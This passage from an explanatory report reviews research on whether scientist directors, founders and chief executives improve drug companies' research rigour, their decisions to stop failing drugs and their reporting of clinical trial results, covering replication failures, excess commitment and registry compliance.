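A company can also get scientific advice from its directors. Masulis and Yao (2025), in *How Scientists on Corporate Boards Drive Innovation by Bridging Research and Development*, examined listed US firms from 1996 to 2018. They looked for outside directors (those who are not the firm's own executives) who had published scientific papers or were inventors with doctorates. Half the firms had at least one such director at some point. About 70% of these directors worked in government, research institutes or other companies, and the rest were academics.

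Firms produced more and better patents in the scientific subjects where their scientific directors had recently published. The directors also seem to have helped with hiring. Inventors who joined a firm from a scientific director's close circle of co-authors and co-inventors outperformed others who joined in the same year. When a scientific director died, the firm's share price fell by an average of 2.42% over three days, significantly more than after the deaths of other outside directors.

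Masulis and Yao used the Human Genome Project, the public effort to map human genes, to look for a causal effect. Its results created opportunities for drug companies that no single company had brought about. Firms that appointed a director with genetics expertise within two years of the results then improved their patenting relative to others in the same industry. But firms chose whether to make these appointments. A company that already had a promising genetics programme had more reason to recruit a geneticist, and might have produced more patents anyway.

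A second approach avoids some of this problem by predicting whether a firm will have a scientific director from the number of such directors at companies in other industries within 60 miles of its headquarters. Firms rarely choose their location based on how many of these directors are nearby. Masulis and Yao again found a positive effect on patenting, after controlling for the number of professors nearby.

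Scientists publish much less after they become chief executives, so their colleagues have fewer chances to check their work. Merton thought this checking was very important.

### Academic founders

Founders have the most influence over how a young company does its research. In *Different founders, different venture outcomes*, Roche, Conti and Rothaermel studied 1,723 US biotechnology and medical device start-ups founded between 2005 and 2012. They classed a start-up as academic if at least one founder was a university professor or student at the time, and 39% met this definition.

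Academic start-ups applied for about as many patents in their first three years as non-academic ones, and raised about as much money in their first five. But they were 8.2 percentage points less likely to have been bought or listed on a stock exchange by May 2016, a large gap given that only 14% of all the start-ups had done either. Companies founded by Nobel laureates, members of the National Academy of Sciences or researchers on a list of the most highly cited did as well as the non-academic ones. Companies founded by professors who published a great deal but had none of these honours did worse than the honoured professors' companies. Buyers and investors may have been responding to reputation as much as to the quality of the science.

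Hong, Guo and colleagues' *When Do Ventures Founded by Research-oriented Entrepreneurs Outperform?* (2022) may help explain the gap. They matched 2,770 start-ups worldwide with a founder who had published in science or engineering to 2,770 similar start-ups without one. When the founder had published in a field relevant to the business, the company was 3.9 percentage points more likely to be sold or listed, compared with an average rate of 26%. When the business was in another field, it did worse than its match. Recruiting co-founders with backgrounds in business, marketing or law could make up for this disadvantage, but investors with those skills did not.

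The two studies are not strictly comparable. Every start-up in Hong and colleagues' sample already had an investor, while many in Roche and colleagues' sample had raised little or nothing. A founder in the later study needed only one publication to qualify and might have left university long before.

Neither study shows whether the founders' experiments were well done. A larger company may buy a biotechnology firm before the firm's drug enters phase 3 trials, when no one yet knows whether the drug works. A founder who delayed a sale to repeat a key experiment would count as slower.

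### Why patents and citations do not measure rigour

Before granting a patent, an examiner must be satisfied that the invention is new, useful and not obvious, but does not repeat the experiments. A US application may even describe experiments that nobody has done, as long as it does not present them as completed. Some inventions don't need scientific experiments. Islam and Zein's example of an inventor CEO still active in office is Reed Hastings of Netflix, whose patents include an envelope for posting DVDs.

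Carelessness can even increase the number of positive results a firm produces. Suppose two laboratories each test 1,000 ideas for new drugs, of which 100 are correct. The careful laboratory runs experiments large enough to detect 80% of the correct ideas, and it mistakes 5% of the wrong ones for correct. The careless laboratory runs small experiments that detect only 20% of the correct ideas. Its staff also know which animals received the drug when they judge the results, so their hopes influence their judgment and they mistake 15% of the wrong ideas for correct. The careful laboratory gets 125 positive results, of which 45 are false, while the careless one gets 155, of which 135 are false.

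| | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ideas with a positive result | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Wrong ideas with a positive result | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| All positive results | 125 | 155 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 64% | 13% |

The careless laboratory has 30 more findings to publish or patent, although most of them are false. If both laboratories were companies, a study that counted patents could rank the careless one higher. Citation counts might correct the ranking once other researchers had tried and failed to use the findings, but that can take years.

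### What happened when drug companies checked academic findings

Two drug companies found out how unreliable published findings could be when they tried to build on them. In 2011, Florian Prinz, Thomas Schlange and Khusru Asadullah of Bayer described their company's experience in *Believe it or not: how much can we rely on published data on potential drug targets?* They asked colleagues about 67 projects from the previous four years, most of them on cancer, in which Bayer had tried to confirm that a molecule was worth targeting with a drug. Bayer's results fully agreed with the published ones in only about 20–25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, disagreements caused serious delays or, more often, led Bayer to stop the project.

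In 2012, *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* reported a lower success rate. Glenn Begley, a former head of cancer research at Amgen, wrote it with Lee Ellis, a cancer surgeon at a university hospital. Over about a decade, Amgen's scientists had tried to confirm the findings of 53 "landmark" papers and succeeded with six, or 11%. When they failed, they tried to contact the original researchers, and in some cases borrowed the researchers' materials or repeated the work under their direction.

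Begley and Ellis also reported that the researchers behind the six papers Amgen confirmed had paid close attention to control groups, the quality of their materials and their own possible bias, and had described all their data. In the papers Amgen could not confirm, the people analysing the results often knew which samples came from the treated group, and many of these papers presented a single experiment.

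Among papers in the most prestigious journals, those Amgen could not confirm were cited about as often as those it could, with an average of 248 citations compared with 231.

Critics objected that neither company named the papers at the time, so other researchers could not check the companies' results. Amgen had signed confidentiality agreements with some of the original researchers, and in 2016 it published details of three failed attempts. Critics also noted that both companies concentrated on new and surprising findings, which are more likely to be wrong than routine ones, so 11% is not an estimate for academic science in general.

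Mina Bissell, a cancer biologist, argued in *The risks of the replication drive* (2013) that a failed replication may be the fault of whoever repeats the work, because some techniques take years to learn. Her laboratory and one in Boston struggled for a long time to get matching results from the same kind of breast tissue. When members of the two teams worked side by side, they discovered that one team was stirring the tissue and the other was gently rocking it.

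Researchers in the later Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology answered the complaint about secrecy by publishing their plans in advance, having them reviewed, and releasing their data. Timothy Errington and colleagues reported in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021) that they had hoped to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail to repeat without asking the original researchers for help, and for about a third of them, those researchers did not reply or were no help.

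Where the original paper reported a positive effect, the effect in the repeated experiment was typically 85% smaller. Of the positive findings, 40% were replicated by a standard that combined five tests. That is much better than Amgen's result, although Amgen used a different standard and different papers. It is still a poor record for leading laboratories, so incompetence or secrecy at the two companies is unlikely to explain most of their failures to replicate findings.

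A leader's academic training does not guarantee rigorous research. People with doctorates, many of them eminent, ran the laboratories whose findings failed to replicate. The scientists at Amgen and Bayer who discovered the problem had much the same training but different incentives. An academic gains from publishing a striking result, while a company about to spend years and many millions of dollars developing a drug based on that result loses heavily if it is false.

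The checking also did not depend on having a scientist in charge. Kevin Sharer, who ran Amgen from 2000 to 2012, was a former naval officer with degrees in engineering and business. Werner Wenning, who ran Bayer until 2010, had joined it as a commercial trainee. Both companies had rigorous laboratories under leaders who were not researchers, though two companies are weak evidence.

These reports do not show that academics are less rigorous than companies, because nobody tested the companies' own laboratory findings in the same way. Clinical trials allow a fairer comparison. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed studies that had compared trials sponsored by drug and device companies with other trials. They found no difference in how well the two groups randomised patients, and the industry trials were more often well blinded. Yet the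 industry trials were about 27% more likely to report favourable results. A well-blinded trial can still be biased, for instance if a company compares its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's.

### Could anyone test leaders directly?

None of the studies of inventors, doctorates, directors or founders described above measured rigour. No well-known study has linked a chief executive's or founder's background to the blinding or size of a company's trials, to changes in their planned outcomes, or to later retractions and failed replications.

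The data for such a study exist. ClinicalTrials.gov records whether a trial is randomised, who is blinded and how many people it enrols. It also keeps earlier versions of each entry, so a researcher can see whether a company changed the main outcome after the trial began. The researcher would have to link these records to the career histories of each company's leaders.

A fair comparison of firms' trials would need to account for the disease and the stage of development, because the right design depends on both. Early trials of drugs for rare cancers often give everyone the drug and have no control group, since there are too few patients to divide. If scientist-led firms run more of these trials, they will look less rigorous than firms that test blood pressure pills on thousands of people.

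A leader's influence also depends on the stage of development. Companies usually discuss the design of a phase 3 trial with the FDA before starting it, and a weak design may prevent approval, so even an indifferent chief executive has a strong reason to meet the agency's standard. Leaders have more freedom in phase 2, and more still in the laboratory, where Amgen and Bayer found the problems. A study limited to phase 3 trials could therefore find no difference even if scientist leaders ran much better laboratories.

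## Do scientist leaders abandon failing drugs sooner?

After each phase of testing, the leaders of a drug company either stop or pay for a bigger trial. For drugs that large companies tested in the 1980s and early 1990s, Guedj and Scharfstein cite average costs of $15 million for phase 1, $24 million for phase 2 and $86 million for phase 3, in 2000 prices. A company that continues with a weak drug wastes that money and exposes patients to side effects for little chance of benefit, but one that stops too early may deprive people of a drug that works.

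Guedj and Scharfstein reduce the decision to a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that a phase 2 trial succeeds, *X* the drug's value if it does, *I* the cost of the trial, and *A* what the company could get for the drug if it stopped now. The company should continue if

*pX* − *I* ≥ *A*.

Managers may also gain something personal from continuing, such as keeping their jobs. If that gain is worth *b* to them, they will continue whenever

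*pX* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*.

Suppose *X* is $300 million, *I* is $24 million and *A* is $6 million. The company should continue only if the drug has at least a 10% chance of success. A manager whose personal gain is worth $15 million will continue even if the chance is as low as 5%.

Scientific training should improve a leader's estimate of *p* if it helps them read trial data. But scientists who discovered a drug may lose standing if it fails, which raises *b*, or they may be too optimistic about it, which has the same effect on the decision. The discoverer of a drug could therefore understand the data better than anyone else in the company and still keep developing it for too long.

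Better judgement does not always mean stopping sooner. Schulich's *Are biopharmas pulling the plug fast enough on drug projects* describes a study suggesting that scientific teams may spend too long on doomed early projects. But the study also recommends patience with drugs that are neither the first of their kind nor close copies of many others.

### Companies with nothing else to develop

Guedj and Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs, all belonging to listed companies. They chose cancer partly because its trials report a common measure, the share of patients whose tumours shrink. They classed companies with annual revenue of $30 million or less as early-stage. Companies just above that threshold all had a drug on the market or close to it, so they classed those as mature.

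| | Drugs in phase 1 | Entered phase 2 within two years | Of those, entered phase 3 within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature firms | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Early-stage firms with less than $30 million in cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Early-stage firms with more cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

Early-stage firms as a whole moved 61% of their drugs into phase 2, but tumours shrank in an average of 6% of patients in those trials, against 12% in mature firms' trials. Among drugs that had moved quickly into phase 2, this difference was statistically significant only after adjusting for cancer type and stage and patients' earlier treatment. By the end of the study, 6% of the early-stage firms' drugs had reached the market, against 15% of the mature firms'.

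Most of the difference came from early-stage firms with plenty of cash. Only one of their 31 phase 2 drugs entered phase 3, compared with about 11 if they had advanced at the mature firms' rate. A shortage of money for phase 3 probably doesn't explain this, since firms with less cash took drugs into phase 3 more often. Still, this part of the result rests on only 41 drugs.

Guedj and Scharfstein attribute the pattern to what managers stand to lose. The manager of a one-drug company who drops it must either close the company or start again on something else, where their expertise may count for less. A senior manager at a large company chooses among many drugs and loses little by dropping one. Cash also matters because a company that has it can pay for the next trial without persuading outside investors, who will usually refuse to fund a poor drug.

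The evidence does not support the idea that early-stage firms were taking bigger gambles, accepting more failures in return for larger successes. Their drugs were about as novel as the mature firms' drugs, and the seven they launched had average first-year sales of $13 million, against $100 million for the mature firms' launches. Large companies may also be better at running trials, as earlier research suggested. That could explain their better phase 2 results, but it would not explain why less capable firms pushed more of their drugs forward.

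Guedj and Scharfstein note that most founders of such companies are academic scientists. They suggest that some scientists start a company instead of selling their discovery because they want to control and profit from what follows. But the study did not record managers' training or who discovered each drug. A former accountant running a company with one drug would have much the same reasons to continue developing it. The results are therefore evidence about the effect of having no other drug to develop, and they do not show how scientific training affects the decision.

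### Late trials and the people who started them

Large companies also find it hard to stop developing failing drugs. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) studied 11,228 projects at US-based companies that had an average of 136 projects in development. Each project was a drug for a particular disease, and had completed a phase 1 or phase 2 trial and met the trial's goals. The companies then abandoned 31% of the projects.

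Guenzel and Liu measured excess commitment by looking at trials that finished late. Companies tell ClinicalTrials.gov when they expect a trial to end, so the delay is the gap between that date and the actual one. The average delay was nearly a year, although half the trials were no more than three months late. A delay costs money and uses up some of the drug's patent life, so it should not make a company more willing to continue. Yet an extra 19 months of delay (one standard deviation) lowered the chance of the company abandoning the drug by about 4 percentage points, or roughly 15% of the usual rate.

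Guenzel and Liu found no significant association between delays and the number of doses tested, independent forecasts of approval or expected sales. This makes it less likely that trials ran late because the researchers were learning something valuable, such as which dose works best. They also used crowding as a natural experiment. Trials in the same area compete for patients, staff and equipment, so when there are more of them, a trial can fall behind for reasons unrelated to the drug's merits. Each month of delay linked to crowding lowered the chance of abandonment by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 for delays in general.

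This natural experiment has two weaknesses. Guenzel and Liu measured the change in crowding up to the date the trial ended, so a trial that ran late for any reason gave its area more time to become crowded. The sample also leaves out companies that abandoned a drug in the middle of a delayed trial. A separate test using exchange rates supports the main result. When the dollar fell and made foreign trials more expensive than planned, companies became less likely to abandon the drugs involved.

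The effect was almost the same at companies with more than ten projects, so a lack of alternatives cannot explain these findings. A six-month delay lowered the chance of abandonment by about 2.2 percentage points if the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the trial, and by about 1.1 points if a new one had arrived in between. This difference narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Guenzel and Liu think that people who feel responsible for starting a trial are reluctant to admit that it was a mistake. Boards may also have hired some of the new chief executives to review old projects.

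Guenzel and Liu call the leaders who stayed "project-initiating", meaning only that they were in office when that phase of testing began. These leaders may have inherited the drug from a predecessor, and few are likely to have discovered it. The finding therefore concerns responsibility for a decision, which is similar to ownership of an idea but not the same thing.

Delays also had a larger effect when more of the chief executive's wealth depended on the share price. The effect was about 50% larger for a chief executive one standard deviation above the average. Guenzel and Liu suggest that investors may treat the cancellation of a late project as a sign of bad management, so executives with more shares and options have more to lose. Founders often own large stakes, so scientist founders might hold on to drugs for this reason even if their scientific training made no difference.

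Personal responsibility has similar effects outside science. Guenzel's *In Too Deep* (2025) examines takeovers in which stock market movements changed the final price after the companies had signed a binding agreement. Buyers that happened to pay more were 8% to 9% less likely to sell the acquired business later. Guenzel and Liu attribute this result to the chief executives who had made the deals. In a 1976 laboratory experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide a research budget between parts of an imaginary company. They gave more to a part that was doing badly if they had chosen it themselves.

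### How much harm does excess commitment cause?

Regulators still have to approve a drug that a company has pursued for too long, so one that reaches the market will not necessarily be dangerous. Guenzel and Liu looked at reports of adverse events, such as hospital stays and deaths, for 438 approved projects. Each month of delay linked to crowding was associated with about 1% more reports, but the estimate is imprecise and consistent with anything from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 6%. This is not good evidence that excess commitment makes marketed drugs less safe, but it does not rule out some harm.

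Those reports also exclude patients who took a weak drug in a trial that the company should never have started. Other patients lose if a company neglects better ideas. For each year of delay, companies started about one fewer new project the following year, compared with a typical four. But some patients with rare diseases benefited. Among drugs for those diseases, a six-month delay raised the chance of eventual approval by 1.5 percentage points, from a little over 10%. A delay that looks excessive to the company can still give patients a treatment when they had few or none before.

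### Do scientists find it harder to let go?

Scientists recognise that they are prone to sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. For *Sunk-Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project*, Perignat and Fleming (2022) interviewed 11 scientists from the drug industry and 8 from universities. One chemist said that scientists "all love our projects" and struggle to know when to let go. Another interviewee had watched a company spend a year on a project that seemed certain to fail, because a powerful physician there was emotionally invested in it.

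Some companies try to counteract this attachment. Interviewees described looking for the next "kill" experiment, the one most likely to show that a project should end. One had worked for a company that gave awards to people who proved with clear data that a project was not worth pursuing. A chief executive of any background could introduce such awards.

The story about the physician suggests that medical training does not protect a leader from becoming too attached to a project, but the person who saw that the project would fail was also a scientist. Perignat and Fleming found their interviewees through recommendations and did not interview executives from sales or finance for comparison. Their study is evidence that scientists can become too attached, but it cannot show whether they do so more than other people.

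According to *Scientists' commitment to underperforming research projects*, past success can lead scientists to put more resources into a failing project, particularly in some social environments. That may matter for companies, since boards and investors tend to favour scientists with distinguished records. But researchers disagree about how common sunk-cost bias is in people generally. In *Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) point out that most of the evidence comes from asking people about imaginary situations, and that the few experiments using real incentives had been inconclusive.

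The Indiana company Endocyte had developed a way to deliver drugs selectively to cancer cells, using technology invented by Philip Low, a chemist at Purdue University, but the trial results were disappointing. In 2017 its chief executive, Mike Sherman, who had previously been its finance chief, ended the in-house programme and acquired an experimental prostate cancer drug from a German company, as IBJ's *Life science companies can learn from failure if they stay flexible* recounts. "Sometimes you can confuse persistence and futility," he said later. Novartis bought Endocyte for $2.1 billion the following year, largely for the new drug, which is now on the market as Pluvicto. An inventor might have found it harder to end the programme, although the trial results could have persuaded an inventor too.

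Nobody appears to have tested whether drug companies stop failing projects sooner under leaders with scientific training, or to have directly compared founders with later chief executives, or a drug's discoverer with other leaders. Researchers would need to record separately whether a leader has scientific training, founded the company or discovered the drug.

Counting abandoned projects is not enough to show whether scientist leaders respond sooner to poor results, because trials also end for other reasons. Epistemic AI (2026), which sells software to drug developers, analysed 3,180 trials that ended early between 2013 and 2023. It reported that business reasons, such as mergers and changes of priority, had overtaken poor results as the leading cause. A chief executive who abandons many drugs may therefore be reorganising the company after a merger rather than responding to evidence.

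A better test would look at how leaders react to relevant news. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied drugs in phase 2 between 1997 and 2014. Companies became more than twice as likely to abandon a drug after a rival's drug failed, if both drugs used the same technology against the same disease. If the rival used a different technology, its failure made no difference on average. Drug companies evidently learn from scientific evidence, but Krieger did not compare types of leader. If scientific training improves judgement, scientist-led firms should react more strongly than others when a drug based on the same technology fails. If attachment matters more, leaders who discovered the drug should react less than scientists the board hired to run the company.

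## Do scientists report trial results more fully than companies do?

Universities and hospitals run thousands of clinical trials, but they report fewer of their results on the main US registry than companies do. Merton thought that scientists regard secrecy as an offence, so they would be expected to report their trials whatever the outcome. The people in charge of university and hospital trials are mostly researchers and physicians with no shareholders to please. If scientific norms were enough to produce openness, these institutions would report more of their results than companies do.

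This evidence compares types of sponsor, meaning the organisation or person legally responsible for a trial. It does not measure company leaders' backgrounds, but it does test an assumption behind the case for scientist leaders, which is that people trained in science will be open because they are scientists.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, examined phase 2 and phase 3 trials that began in 2007 or later and ended by 2019. Her data contain 147,413 pairings of a trial with a disease. A trial typically appears under two diseases, so there are far fewer trials than the more than 147,000 reported in UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored*. In about 34% of the pairings, the sponsor posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov within two years of the trial's end.

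The UCLA summary also says that drug companies' reporting rates were about 25% lower than those of public sponsors, such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Kao left universities, hospitals and individual investigators out of that comparison, a third group that makes up 44% of her data. The averages in her tables allow a rough calculation for all three groups.

| Sponsor | Share of the data | Posted results within two years |
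|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | 3% | about 62% |
| Companies | 54% | about 41% |
| Universities, hospitals and individual investigators | 44% | about 23% |

Companies reported trial results less fully than public bodies did, by about 21 percentage points, or a third. But they reported them much more fully than universities and hospitals, where most academic scientists work.

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials that the 2007 US law clearly covered and whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 41% of these trials by the law's one-year deadline and for 64% overall.

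Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors, after adjusting for factors such as the trial's phase and the sponsor's experience. If a university had a 30% chance of reporting a trial on time, a comparable company would have a 57% chance. Companies' odds of reporting at all, on time or late, were 1.6 times as high. US government bodies reported the smallest share on time, 31%, but they had only 194 trials due.

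### Why the results differ

Both studies found that companies report more than universities and hospitals, but they put government bodies at opposite ends of the ranking. One reason may be that they covered different trials. Kao counted trials whether or not the law required their results, while DeVito and colleagues left out those that the law did not clearly cover or that had official permission to report late, which mostly helps companies. Monique Anderson and colleagues, who studied more than 13,000 trials in 2015, estimated that 45% of the industry-funded ones did not have to report results, compared with 6% of those funded by the NIH. A study that treats all these trials alike will therefore make companies look less compliant than they are.

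The period also matters, because many of Kao's trials ended before the 2017 rule, when sponsors disagreed about which trials the law covered. The trials in the later audit were due to report results from January 2018, after the rule had settled most of those disagreements.

The ranking also depends on the deadline a study uses. DeVito and colleagues found that reporting rose sharply as the one-year deadline approached, especially among companies. Once a trial was overdue, though, companies were less likely than universities to report its results. Anderson and colleagues had seen a similar pattern. After one year, sponsors had reported results for 17% of industry-funded trials, 8% of NIH-funded trials and 6% of those with other government or academic funding. After five years the figures were about 42%, 39% and 28%, so the NIH-funded trials had nearly caught up. Slow sponsors look better in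 a study with a two-year limit, like Kao's, than in one that stops at the legal deadline.

Finally, both studies relied mainly on the registry to measure reporting, but academics often publish in journals instead. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Of these, 46% had results on a registry, while 69% had led to a journal article. Counting articles, conference abstracts and registry entries together, 58% of the trials had reported results within two years and 81% within five. Registry figures alone therefore understate how much universities report.

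However, journal articles don't fully substitute for registry entries, which earlier research cited by DeVito and colleagues found to be more complete in many respects than the matching articles. Authors can devote most of an article to the outcomes that look good, while the registry asks for every main and secondary outcome planned in advance, as well as side effects.

### Has reporting improved?

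Audits of compliance with the US law have found higher reporting rates over time. Andrew Prayle and colleagues published one of the first in 2012. In April 2026 the FDA said that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* cites a lower figure, 21.5%, from an independent tracking tool.

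| Audit | Trials examined | Posted on time | Posted at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prayle and colleagues (2012) | Completed in 2009 | 22% | – |
| Anderson and colleagues (2015) | Completed 2008–2012 | 13% | 38% |
| DeVito and colleagues (2020) | Due by September 2019 | 41% | 64% |
| FDA (2026) | Past the deadline in 2026 | – | 70% |
| Independent tracker (2026) | Past the deadline in 2026 | – | 79% |

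Some of the improvement comes from better counting, because the first two audits included trials the law did not cover. The later figures also include older trials whose sponsors have had years to post their results. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that sponsors in Europe post only 48% of results within the legal time limit. The European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures.

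The FDA sent reminders about missing trial results to more than 2,200 companies and academic researchers. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", but the agency did not say in its announcement how many of the missing results belonged to each group.

### What scientists do when no law applies

*Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2021) found that these universities had not posted results on the US registry for 1,468 trials that had finished more than 13 months earlier, about nine in ten of their registered trials that old. The study identified only four that clearly fell under the US law on reporting results, although a 2020 court ruling extended the law to some older trials and may have added more. No British or European law required the universities to post the others' results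 on that registry. The World Health Organization recommends posting results anyway, but only 26 trials met its standards.

*Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia* (2026) found an even wider gap between sponsors than the US audits did. Companies had posted results for 119 of their 247 completed trials (48%), and other sponsors for 26 of 686 (4%). This is weak evidence that companies have higher principles, because many of their trials there probably belong to international programmes that US law covers, while a local hospital's own trial usually has no such obligation.

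TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, thinks universities seldom conceal results deliberately. In its view, academics do little for their careers by reporting that a treatment did not help patients. They may also have no one to remind them to report. A survey published in 2018 found that only 35% of US academic organisations had a policy on reporting results, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

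Merton's account is compatible with this, because it relies on scientists checking one another's work. Reporting a failed trial in a registry brings scientists hardly any recognition, and colleagues may never notice if the entry is missing.

### Why companies stay silent

Another reason for companies not to report results is that rivals may use them. Kao found that reporting was less common where more sponsors had recently run trials for the same disease. After adjusting for differences such as trial size and length, Kao found that having 10% more competing trials was associated with a little under 3% less reporting.

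Diseases that attract many companies may differ in other ways, so Kao also looked at reporting after the FDA approved a rival's drug. She used only approvals with priority review, a faster process for drugs that could significantly improve on existing treatments. Companies know that such a drug is under review but cannot predict exactly when the FDA will approve it. After an approval, companies were about 5 percentage points less likely to report new trials for the same disease within two years, a 13% fall from their usual rate of 41%. Reporting rates had not been diverging beforehand, which makes it more likely that the approval caused the fall.

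After the approval, reporting fell by about 6 points both among projects that companies later dropped and among those that moved forward, although the second estimate is less certain. This fits Verrecchia's idea of a proprietary cost, because a competitor can learn from a good result which patients to enrol or which disease to try next. It fits Makary's accusation less well, although companies could have had a reason to hide failures, since a drug that looked acceptable before the approval could look poor beside the new one. Kao estimates that companies would have reported another 1,374 trials if competition had not affected reporting.

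Patents give companies another reason to delay reporting trial results. To win a patent on a new use for a drug, a company must show that the use was not already public, and its own published results could count against it. Kao found that for diseases with more competition, the gap between filing such a patent and posting the results was 23 months longer on average.

Competition may also affect research rigour. After a rival's approval, companies were 1.6% less likely to randomise patients and about 4% less likely to blind both patients and doctors. Kao calls these effects small, although the UCLA summary says trials in competitive markets were "much less likely" to use these safeguards.

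### What rivals have already revealed

A company's decision to report trial results also depends on what its rivals have disclosed. In 2023, Vedran Capkun, Yun Lou, Clemens Otto and Yin Wang published a study of this using 4,794 observations of companies' trials from 2008 to 2014. Capkun and Wang explain in *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation* that a company was less likely to report its results when more results on the same medical conditions were already public. The effect was stronger where competition was fierce and weaker when the company was ahead of its rivals.

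They suggest that companies report trial results partly to stop investors from undervaluing them. Once rivals have published, investors know more about how similar drugs perform, so a company gains less from publishing its own results, but doing so still helps its competitors.

In the simplified version of Verrecchia's model, a share of firms equal to twice the cost of disclosure, *c*, stayed silent. If rivals' results narrow the range of possible values from 1 to a width of *w*, that share becomes

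2*c*/*w*.

With a cost of 0.1, halving the range raises the share from a fifth to two-fifths.

A simpler explanation for some of the pattern is that rivals' results may persuade a company to abandon its drug, and its staff may then not bother to report a trial that no longer matters to them. The sample included only companies that reported some trials promptly but not others, so the finding may not apply to companies that always obey the law or always ignore it.

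### Large sponsors report more

The sponsor's size seems to matter more than whether it is a company. DeVito and colleagues divided sponsors into four groups by how many trials they had registered. Compared with the group that had registered the fewest, the group that had registered the most had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time and 17 times the odds of reporting at all. Large sponsors can employ specialists to post results, while a doctor running a single trial may not know the rules.

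The Good Pharma Scorecard, which ranks companies on transparency, shows the same difference within the drug industry. In 2021 Sydney Axson and colleagues used it to assess the companies behind new drugs that the FDA approved in 2016 and 2017. The scorecard measures whether companies register their trials, publish the results, comply with the 2007 law and share data with other researchers. Only 7 of 42 companies met every measure. The typical large company scored 95%, and the typical smaller one 59%.

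All these smaller companies had won approval for a drug, so they were more successful than most start-ups, many of which have never completed a phase 3 trial. Scientists lead small firms more often than large ones, so anyone who compares firms without accounting for size could mistake a shortage of staff for a lack of candour.

### A law without fines

The law allows the FDA to fine a sponsor $10,000 a day, before adjusting for inflation, for each trial with overdue results. By September 2019 the agency had collected nothing, though DeVito and colleagues calculated that it could have collected more than $4 billion.

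The FDA begins with a private warning, called a pre-notice, and can follow it with a public notice of noncompliance. It sent its first public notice in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma. By spring 2026 it had sent 232 pre-notices and eight public notices but imposed no fines, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

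A campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned the FDA to start fining sponsors. The FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. TranspariMED blames part of the delay on the wording of the law, because FDA staff must study each trial's files to find out whether the law covers it.

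Even regular fines might not worry the largest companies. Kao points out that a full year's penalty for one trial would be $3.65 million, while AbbVie's drug Humira brought in $20.7 billion in 2021. The same penalty could be serious for a start-up with no product to sell.

Capkun and Wang consider the rule effectively voluntary. A chief executive who posts results on time is therefore not simply avoiding a fine, which makes the records more useful for studying leaders. Companies do not ignore the deadline, though, since Capkun and Wang found a cluster of disclosures just before day 365 among those that met it. Preparing results takes time, but a leader who cared only about informing doctors would otherwise have no reason to wait that long.

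### What did the law change?

The law seems to have had a large effect on trials of drugs that reached the market. Constance Zou and colleagues (2018) examined 142 trials behind 37 psychiatric and neurological drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. Companies posted results on the registry for 10% of the trials from before the law and all 41 from after it. Before the law, trials with positive results were about 50% more likely than others to appear in a journal, but afterwards companies published both kinds.

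The law may deserve only part of the credit, because leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005 and several drug companies faced scandals over hidden results around the same time. Companies also did not necessarily start reporting on time. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to post results was longer than the one-year limit.

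Po-Hsuan Hsu and colleagues also found that companies were more likely to suspend a project when the registry had exposed them to more results from other firms' related trials. This openness may save a competitor millions of dollars and spare patients from joining a trial of a drug that is unlikely to work, but the company posting the results does not receive that benefit.

The law also affected how some companies raised money. Cyrus Aghamolla and Richard Thakor (2022) found that privately owned drug developers became more likely to list on a stock exchange after the law passed. Staying private lets a company keep more secrets, but the law reduced that advantage by requiring both private and listed companies to report their trials.

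### From sponsors to individual leaders

Comparing universities with companies cannot separate the effect of scientific training from the effect of the workplace, so academic scientists' poor record on the registry does not mean that a scientist running a company would report less than other people would. A professor who becomes a chief executive may gain a compliance department that the university lacked, but also gains competitors, and investors who may react badly to a disappointing result.

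None of the reporting studies described here recorded who ran the companies, and no well-known study links a chief executive's background to whether the company posts its trial results. A researcher looking for such a link could start with the data and software that DeVito and colleagues published.

Kao found that firms reduce their reporting by an average of 13% when a rival's drug is approved, so these approvals would be a good opportunity to compare leaders. If scientists bring scientific norms with them, the firms they lead should reduce their reporting by less than that. If leaders who understand the technology worry more about what competitors could learn, their firms should reduce it by more, and the effect should be clearest for inventor CEOs whose own patents are at stake.

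## Do scientist executives and directors tell investors more about risk?

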